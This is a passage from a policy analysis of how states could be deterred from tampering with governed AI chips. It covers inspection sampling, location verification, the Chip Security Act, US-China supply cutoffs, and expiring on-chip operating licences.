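But the model overstates how dependable punishment is for chips. Everyone can see a war, and Nakao's aggressor suffers the punishment whenever it fights, so q and r are both effectively 1. If the aggressor expected to suffer it only 15% of the time, as in the worked example, each unit of punishment would deter only 15% as much, and the two thresholds in Nakao's illustration would move to about 0.5 and 5.2. Denial alone would then be best for a much wider range of defenders, including many that should rely on punishment under the original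 numbers.

Some of Nakao's other assumptions don't fit chips well either. In the model, the defender has one budget, and a unit spent on denial can't also support punishment. With chips, a seal that records interference or a key that wipes itself can do both. There is also no single budget, since manufacturers and their customers pay for hardening while governments pay for sanctions. Nobody has shown that the returns to hardening start slowly and later level off, as they do for military force. Nakao also warns that the model has only two players and may not describe a world with allies and bystanders. A chip can pass through several countries before it reaches its user, and any of them could help or hinder enforcement.

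### How others detect tampering

Because q covers both detection and attribution, a 70% chance of each makes q only about 50%.

The registry that Aarne and Petrie propose helps with attribution, because inspectors can use it to find out whose chip has a broken seal. Besides chips, it would cover data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories, all open to random inspection.

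How many chips inspectors have to check depends on how many the state has opened. The arithmetic is the same as for factory tests of one device in 1,000, which have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Each of those devices has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. For a sampling rate s and n compromised devices, the general formula is:

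Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote, where they mislabel it as the chance that testers sample none of the compromised devices. Their 63% figure is correct.

The formula shows how much easier it is for inspectors in data centres to catch large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering. The table assumes a stock of 100,000 chips and that they always recognise a chip that someone has opened.

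| Chips the state has opened | Inspections for a 50% chance of finding one | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| 10 | about 6,700 | about 26,000 |
| 100 | about 690 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | about 69 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | about 7 | about 30 |

A state would struggle to hide the thousands of chips it wants for a training run from even a small inspection team. Random inspections would do little to deter someone who needs to open only one chip to extract a model, because inspectors would have to check half of all chips for an even chance of finding that one, and no inspectorate could check that many.

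The assumption that inspectors always recognise tampering is optimistic. If they miss it half the time, they have to inspect about twice as many chips, at least where the table's numbers are small. Factory tests have a similar weakness. To save money, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving the most expensive test, detailed imaging of the chip, to only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one sampled device in ten, they would have less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 devices with a flaw that only imaging reveals.

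A flaw found at the factory is also harder to attribute than a broken seal in a data centre. The designer, the manufacturer, the packaging firm or an intelligence agency with someone inside any of them could have put it there. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random to make such a flaw less useful. A state that buys 1% of a factory's output would then receive only about ten of the 1,000 devices it had compromised.

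Inspectors can only visit places they know about, so Aarne and Petrie expect governments to use their intelligence agencies as well. Agencies could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, investigate possible front companies, and watch whether a rival's AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. Intelligence agencies have already helped the International Atomic Energy Agency find undeclared nuclear facilities. But a government may be reluctant to publish such evidence because that could expose its source. It might then be sure of a violation but unable to convince the allies whose help it needs for sanctions.

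These methods work better together. If inspections, location checks and intelligence had independent chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of revealing the tampering, at least one would reveal it about half the time. But others might attribute the tampering in only 70% of those cases, which would lower q to about 35% and raise the penalty in the first example from $47 billion to $67 billion. The methods also may not be independent. Inspectors and location checks would both compare a chip with its registry entry, so someone who falsified the registry could evade both.

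### Missing chips

A random inspection can find an opened chip only if the chip is still among those that inspectors can select. Its owner could say that it failed and was scrapped, or that someone stole it. AI chips often fail, so many reports of failure will be true.

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips normally scraps 5% of them a year. If its operator falsely reports 6%, it has 1,000 working chips that are recorded as scrapped. Inspectors who knew the true failure rate would notice, since chance would rarely change the total by more than 200. In practice, failure rates depend on cooling, workload and the age of the chips, so an operator could probably explain an extra percentage point.

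Aarne and Petrie would require owners to discard failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. The operator would then have to hand over 6,000 chips, and inspectors could check them for tampering. They also suggest that chips log when they are switched off, so owners have to explain any gaps, and that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras to watch the racks.

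An operator that has tampered with a chip could claim that the chip burned, was stolen or never arrived. A regulator could hold operators responsible for every missing chip, whatever the reason. Excuses would then be useless, and the regulator would not have to prove tampering. But the rule would also penalise operators who really were robbed. It would do little against a state that needs just one chip, since the penalty for one missing chip could hardly be very large.

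### False alarms and late discoveries

Penalising the innocent weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the other side believes that compliance will spare it. Suppose a state that obeys the rules has a chance f of being wrongly accused. Obeying then has an expected penalty too, and what deters the state is the difference between the two:

S > (p·V − K) / ((q − f)·r)

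If f is 10%, the penalties in the worked example rise from $47 billion to $58 billion and from $527 billion to $658 billion. If a state is as likely to be accused when it complies as when it cheats, no penalty will deter it.

Automatic checks could produce many false alarms because most chips are where they should be. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 chips are somewhere they shouldn't be, and a check flags 90% of those but also 1% of the others, perhaps because of network faults. The check would raise 900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm on its own is slightly more likely to be false than real.

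Repeating the check would remove many false alarms, since most faults get fixed and most smuggled chips are never returned. It also takes time, during which a violator can keep using its chips. A large training run can finish within a few months, so an inspector who comes once a year could easily arrive after it has ended. A broken seal would still be there, and other states could still punish the violation, but the violator would already have its model and would still have it after the chips were taken back.

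The value of quick detection therefore depends on what the state wants the chips for. If it needs the opened chips to serve users for two years, and others could make it stop after six months, it would get only about a quarter of the benefit. If it wanted only one training run and finished it within six months, detection at that point would come too late to prevent it.

### Location verification

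Most of the recent effort to raise q has gone into finding smuggled chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed that regulators use location data to decide where to investigate and to find stolen or missing chips. The method that has attracted the most attention is ping-based verification, which times exchanges between a chip and trusted servers.

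*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that regulators could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. It recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A trusted third party would run the servers, and a single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

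Jacob Feldgoise, one of the assessment's three researchers, explained the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

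Feldgoise said the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that the exact amount is "unknowable". One reason is that nobody knows q for smuggling today. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but any such estimate depends partly on a guess about undetected cases. Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden. In the worked example, a fall in q from 50% to 10% would raise the necessary penalty from $47 billion to about $233 billion.

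Location checks are also less useful against a state that tampers with its own chips, because it can open them in the data centre where they are registered without changing their location. The checks might still show that the chips had gone offline, but chips also go offline for repairs. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the checks can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting computing power over the internet from chips that stay in Malaysia.

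Sources disagree about how well location checks resist deliberate deception. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, supports the checks. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, it points out that delaying a chip's answer only widens the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. But slow networks have the same effect, so a strict limit would produce more false alarms. The argument also depends on the answer coming from the right chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key that identifies the chip. It proposes recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, though a state with many chips and a good laboratory would be a much harder test.

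### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory for exported AI chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year after the Act became law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping-based check or periodic audits at the buyer's premises.

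Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random. This is a serious weakness unless the wording changes, because the sampling arithmetic works only if the owner can't predict the inspection. An operator who knows the date can put borrowed chips in the racks or move incriminating ones out, so checking more chips would hardly help.

The bill deals with false alarms by giving exporters a "reasonable time" to check or fix a mechanism before they must report a problem to the Commerce Department. They would have to report when the mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it is allowed to be, or when there is evidence of tampering. A short period would produce many false reports, but a long one would give smugglers more time to move chips while blaming a faulty mechanism.

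In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that of course the company could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

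Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits what Nvidia has built. According to a report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as part of a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install. However, Foster's account supports only the claim that chips can be located when customers cooperate, which is much easier than catching a state that is trying to hide them.

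A voluntary tool also tends to miss the smugglers it is meant to find, since they have no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their products when American officials audit them. The company said the tool already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China in two years is more than four times as large.

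Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't say what would happen to a customer that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so older chips such as the H100 would need another kind of check. The requirement could still raise q, because investigators now have a reason to look at any cloud company that declines to install the tool.

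Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Under questioning, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening statement about remote access to chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as well as smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks can't detect remote access.

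On the same day, Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three under consideration. On 4 December, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress could release the bill's text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in this year's.

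Even then, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until about December 2027 if the final text keeps the committee's deadlines. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be required until about the end of 2030. Chips exported without a mechanism in the meantime would be harder to find, so a state planning to misuse them would have reason to estimate a lower q.

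## Would cutting off future chip supplies deter a state?

If a state breaks open its governed chips, its suppliers can refuse to sell it more, without using force or needing access to its territory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty under which only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

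### What suppliers could stop

A state can buy finished AI chips, rent them from a data centre abroad or make its own. Making them requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. It also requires design software, chip-making machines, and the engineers and spare parts to keep those machines running. The timings in this table are rough.

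| Supply | Main suppliers | When a cutoff would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | Data-centre operators abroad | Immediately |
| Servicing and spare parts | Makers of chip-making machines in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Within months, as machines break down |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | When stockpiles run out |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (United States), mostly using factories in Taiwan | Over one to three years, as installed chips fall behind |
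| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | With the next generation of chips |
| New chip-making machines | The same firms that service them | Over several years, as new factories fail to open |

A state that rents chips loses access to them as soon as the operator closes its account. Chips that a state already owns keep working unless the supplier can switch them off remotely. They take a year or more to fall behind newer chips, so a state that wanted its opened chips for a single training run could finish it before the cutoff mattered much. Losing future supplies would be far more serious for a state that wanted to keep up with the best models for a decade.

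The other cutoffs mainly hurt states that make their own chips. Memory and spare parts are small enough to stockpile, so a state that expects a cutoff can delay the damage. Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* lists Chinese chip-equipment makers that buy power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, European, Japanese and South Korean firms. Cutting off these parts would eventually reduce output even at factories that use only Chinese equipment.

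### How large is the penalty?

A state cut off from future chip supplies loses the difference between the chips it would have had and the best it can get instead. The price of the lost chips is a poor measure of this harm, because the state keeps the money and can spend it on something else.

Suppose a state spends $10 billion a year on foreign chips that are worth $25 billion to it. After a cutoff, it spends the same amount on domestic chips, which are worth $16 billion to it in the first year, $19 billion in the second and $22 billion in the third. The cutoff costs it $9 billion, $6 billion and then $3 billion, or $18 billion in all. In the earlier example, a state expected to gain $7 billion from tampering. The threat of a cutoff would deter that state only if it thought the chance of being cut off was at least 39%.

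Cutting off chip supplies would cost a state with no chip industry and no other supplier $15 billion a year, or $45 billion over three years. A 16% chance of that loss would be enough to deter it. The $45 billion figure is probably too low, because the world's computing power is growing so fast. At the 2.3-fold annual growth that Petrie and Aarne cite, a state that wants to keep its share of that computing power has to add 1.3 times its existing stock in the next year, and a cutoff would prevent this.

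So a cutoff is a much better deterrent against a state that only buys chips than against one that also makes them.

### A threat needs something left to lose

A supplier can only threaten to cut off chips it is still selling. If it sells a state half of what the state would like to buy, it can threaten at most that half. But every chip it sells also makes the state more capable today, and the supplier can't take the chip back. Capability denial therefore conflicts with deterrence, because a total ban gives the state the fewest chips but also leaves the supplier with the least to withhold as punishment.

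An exporter that has banned chips can still threaten to stop other supplies, such as machine servicing or cloud access. It can also offer to lift the ban. If a state believes the offer, it has something to lose by cheating, even though no chips are arriving yet. Belfield's treaty relies on such an offer, since a state outside it could gain access to chips by accepting the safeguards. But the exporter has to say what the state must do to get the chips, and deliver them once the state has done it.

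Nobody has yet cut off a state for tampering with governed chips. The best available evidence comes from the restrictions that the United States and China have imposed on each other for other reasons since 2022.

### 2022 to 2024: controls without conditions

On 7 October 2022, the United States began requiring licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, the rules on chip production were more significant. Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced process) needed licences for American products, and officials would normally refuse to grant them. The rules also limited what Americans could do for Chinese companies that made advanced chips.

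The chip controls were a form of capability denial. They could slow China down but gave it no reason to behave differently, because the United States didn't name anything China could do to have them lifted. Nvidia had warned in August 2022 that about $400 million of quarterly sales were at risk. It limited its losses by designing the A800 and H800, which fell just under the legal limits. When the United States tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover these chips too, Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. Chinese companies could still buy from Nvidia, but each round of controls left them with a less useful product.

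In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals used in electronics and weapons. The ban punished the United States for a step it had already taken, but didn't get the memory controls lifted.

### 2025: both sides use cutoffs to bargain

In April 2025 the United States halted sales of the H20. The same month, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of global rare-earth refining at more than 90%.

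These cutoffs quickly hurt companies. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it couldn't get enough magnets. At the end of May, the United States also stopped sales of chip design software to China.

By July the two governments had traded these restrictions away. China issued rare-earth licences faster, and the United States restored the software. The H20 decision lasted just three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said publicly that the H20's return was part of the deal over magnets. So China's cutoff changed American policy within a few months, but this was compellence, and the United States got something in return.

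Sales of the H20 never really recovered. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip could be tracked or switched off remotely, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. After three rounds of American restrictions in less than three years, the officials had good reason to doubt that supplies would last. The regulators' question also supports the concern that on-chip controls push rivals to make their own chips, which leaves less trade that a supplier can threaten to cut off.

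In October 2025, China announced far broader controls. They added five more rare earths and covered products made abroad with Chinese material, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts that China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. The United States dropped its tariff threat and suspended a weeks-old rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Pottinger had recommended a similar rule in 2023.

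China largely kept its ability to threaten further restrictions. It kept the licence requirement for the first seven rare earths, so foreign buyers still see that it can restrict supply. It suspended the wider controls without repealing them, so the trade continues and China can still threaten to stop it.

### 2026: the H200 and remote access

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 though a generation behind the best. The chips would pass through the United States, which would collect 25% of the sales. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. But according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Kessler told Congress on 14 July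 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

Beijing caused most of the delay in H200 deliveries to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries. The United States had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that China refused most H200 deliveries, and cites Jacob Feldgoise's view that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

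Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. The China sales were about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

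By then the US government had turned to restricting cloud access. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to restrict this, saying it aimed to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls (BIS, 2026).

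According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies with headquarters in China with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the customer is, with an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States.

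Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is the clearest conditional threat of a supply cutoff that the United States has made, because it sets a deadline and specifies what the target must do. It is aimed at operators that depend on Nvidia, not at China itself. The threat has a fair chance of working, since a data centre in Malaysia that lost access to new American chips would have few good alternatives.

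The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Kress expects demand from other customers to make up for the loss. When chips are scarce, a supplier that cuts off one buyer can sell to another, so the threat costs less to carry out. It would cost more if demand for AI chips fell.

On 9 November, a week before the rule, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported that China and the United States formalised an extension of their trade truce that day. The possibility that China would end the suspension didn't stop the United States from issuing the rule. China responded cautiously. On 17 November its commerce ministry promised countermeasures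 if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

A week later, China extended another suspension. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that curbs on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to the United States will stay on hold until 27 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes this as an effort to avoid escalation after that month's summit between Trump and Xi. China may be saving its threat for the trade talks, or it may be reluctant to carry it out because foreign buyers who lose their supply again will spend more on developing other sources. American officials can't easily tell which, and they may now consider retaliation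 less likely than they did in 2025.

### How much does China depend on foreign chips?

The research firm IDC counted shipments of data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares below and the number of chips for Nvidia and Huawei. The other numbers are calculated from the shares.

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Chips |
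|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others, Chinese and foreign | 19% | about 380,000 |

The five named Chinese suppliers together have 47% of the market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the share of all Chinese suppliers above half. Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That doesn't match IDC's count, though it could be true of more recent months. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the domestic share to reach 90%.

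These figures count chips, not computing power. One advanced Nvidia chip can do the work of several weaker ones, so Chinese suppliers may have a much smaller share of the computing power than of the shipments. Given Kessler's testimony in July, few of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H200s and most were probably weaker models, unless IDC also counted chips that entered China illegally.

China depends most on Nvidia for training frontier models. Li finds that Nvidia still leads there, and Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad. China gets the chips it would miss most by smuggling or renting them. The United States is already trying to stop both, so it can hardly offer to let them continue in exchange for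 good behaviour.

Chips sold under Chinese brands can still depend on foreign suppliers. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, which suggests that some of them still want to. Chinese factories also need foreign machines and parts. The United States has already restricted the most advanced of these, but it and its allies could still withhold older machines, spare parts and servicing.

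### Does selling chips preserve leverage?

Jensen Huang has argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April 2026 he said on a podcast that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Applied to deterrence, the argument would be that Chinese companies have more to lose from a cutoff if they build their software and data centres around American chips. Opponents reply that Chinese laboratories would immediately use the chips to catch up with American laboratories, while the United States might never use its leverage. A chip sold this year can train models for several years, even if later deliveries stop.

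The H200 deal was a partial test, and it supports neither side very well. The United States offered to sell the chips, but China turned most of them down, so the deal created little dependence and helped Chinese laboratories less than its critics had feared. China bought $2.4 billion of chips in its best quarter, so when sales stopped in November, it lost at most about $10 billion of chips a year. At an assumed $30,000 each, that quarter's purchases would be about 80,000 chips, while Huawei shipped an average of 286,000 per quarter in the first half of the year.

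The case for selling assumes that the seller can decide how dependent the buyer becomes, but China's government has limited chip imports. Selling to such a buyer preserves leverage only if the buyer wants the chips enough to accept the risk of being cut off, and each cutoff makes that less likely.

Pottinger recommends that the United States and its allies keep selling chips to China, with some exceptions such as chips for advanced weapons, but restrict the tools and parts needed to make chips. Pottinger compares chips to oil and says the aim is to prevent China "from becoming OPEC", not to stop it from buying oil. This combination makes more sense than selling everything or nothing, because chip sales reduce demand for Chinese chips while the restrictions limit their supply, so China depends on imports for longer. It might have preserved real leverage over AI chips in 2023, but that would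 be harder now because Huawei ships almost as many chips in China as Nvidia does and Beijing is protecting its market.

The argument for selling chips is stronger when the buyer has no chip industry, because it can't replace its imports and is more vulnerable to a cutoff. It is also stronger when the chips have built-in controls that block forbidden work, since they give the buyer less dangerous capability before any cutoff.

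Congress, by contrast, is preparing to ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, as Faisal reported on 4 December. A ban in law would deny capability more reliably than the changing decisions of the past two years. But it would also be harder for a president to lift as part of an agreement, so future access to those chips would be less useful as a reward for compliance.

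### Do cutoffs speed up self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted its access to AI chips. Pottinger cites official guidelines from 2014 that set a target of meeting 70% of the country's semiconductor demand with domestic production by 2025, and a 2017 estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies. The controls therefore can't have caused the policy, but they may have led Beijing to spend more on it and pursue it more urgently. In December 2022, two months after the first controls, Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing about another $150 billion in subsidies and tax credits.

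The market figures suggest that restrictions on finished chips helped Chinese suppliers. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips to China in the half-year than a year earlier, a fall of 44%. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, enough to replace about half of that loss, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. The figures can't show how much each contributed, because Beijing was discouraging imports while Washington was restricting exports.

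Restrictions on manufacturing equipment, by contrast, limit what Chinese suppliers can produce. A Chinese chip designer with plenty of customers still can't deliver if its factories lack machines. Pottinger says that export controls tend to delay an adversary's access to technology rather than deny it, and the first four years of controls fit that pattern. Chinese suppliers have gained about half of their home market, but the country's best laboratories still seem to want Nvidia's chips for their largest training runs.

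The threat of a cutoff therefore weakens once the target starts preparing for it. A state that sees a serious risk of losing its supply will invest in alternatives whether or not it plans to tamper. By the time it has enough governed chips to make tampering worthwhile, it may also have enough domestic chips to withstand a cutoff. In a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes, Xi described a related strategy of making international production chains more dependent on China, as a "deterrent capability" against foreigners who might cut off its supplies.

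### How many suppliers have to take part?

A cutoff fails if the state can buy the same chips elsewhere. Pottinger sees alternative sources of supply as the critical weakness of export controls and wants a new version of COCOM, the group of 17 countries that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Netherlands and Japan matter most because of their chip-making machines. Pottinger also lists South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and Israel.

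The number of governments needed for a cutoff depends on the product. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so the Dutch government could stop that trade by itself. A cutoff of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would need both South Korea and the United States. If each required government is 90% likely to take part, and they decide independently, a cutoff that needs three governments has a 73% chance of going ahead, and one that needs six has a 53% chance. Requiring more governments therefore lowers r, the decision rule's term for the chance that others carry out the threat.

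The United States can pressure reluctant allies through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which bars foreign companies from selling blacklisted Chinese firms anything made with American tools, software or designs. This works as long as foreign manufacturers can't do without American technology, but using the rule often gives them more reason to find substitutes.

Even American agencies don't always agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury and other departments had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports while the Commerce Department stood in the way. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the November rule, according to TechSpot. A state considering whether to open its chips would notice how long one government took to act against a widely known practice,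 and might expect several governments to take longer.

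## Can chips already delivered be switched off as a penalty?

Cutting off future supplies leaves a state's existing chips running. But if those chips need regular permission to work, whoever grants it could stop them by withholding it, and the state would feel the effect within days or weeks.

### How a licence lapses

A chip's owner controls the building and its network, and so can block a remote signal telling the chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission to run that expires.

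Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how existing chips could do this with new firmware. Each operating licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of work. The unit of work is the clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts up or uses up its last licence, it looks in its memory for a new one.
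2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any it has used before, allows a plausible amount of work and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If everything is in order, it records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute.

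Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip doesn't have to be online, because its owner can request licences by email. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that licences could arrive on physical media.

Shorter licences make the penalty take effect sooner, but they also give an honest owner less time to deal with a network failure. Owners could stockpile licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

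### Forced updates

Compulsory firmware updates can have the same effect. In the scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, each firmware version specifies its own lifetime, which a clock on the device tracks. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version before that lifetime ends, the device locks down. The first versions might last only a month so that developers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer.

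Whoever signs the updates can switch chips off by withholding an update, though much less selectively than with a licence. All devices normally get the same update, so withholding it would also disable the chips of states that had done nothing wrong.

### What happens when someone opens a chip

Petrie and Aarne argue that the right tamper response depends on what the enclosure protects. If the danger is data theft, the device should wipe its secrets and alert others, for example by stopping a regular "all OK" signal.

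But a chip without its keys may still be able to compute. To prevent forbidden work, the response has to disable the chip permanently before the intruder can disable the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest a voltage surge, which engineers could add to existing designs, or microscopic fuses throughout the chip, which designers would have to include from the start. They also mention a more experimental option, a material that burns out critical parts.

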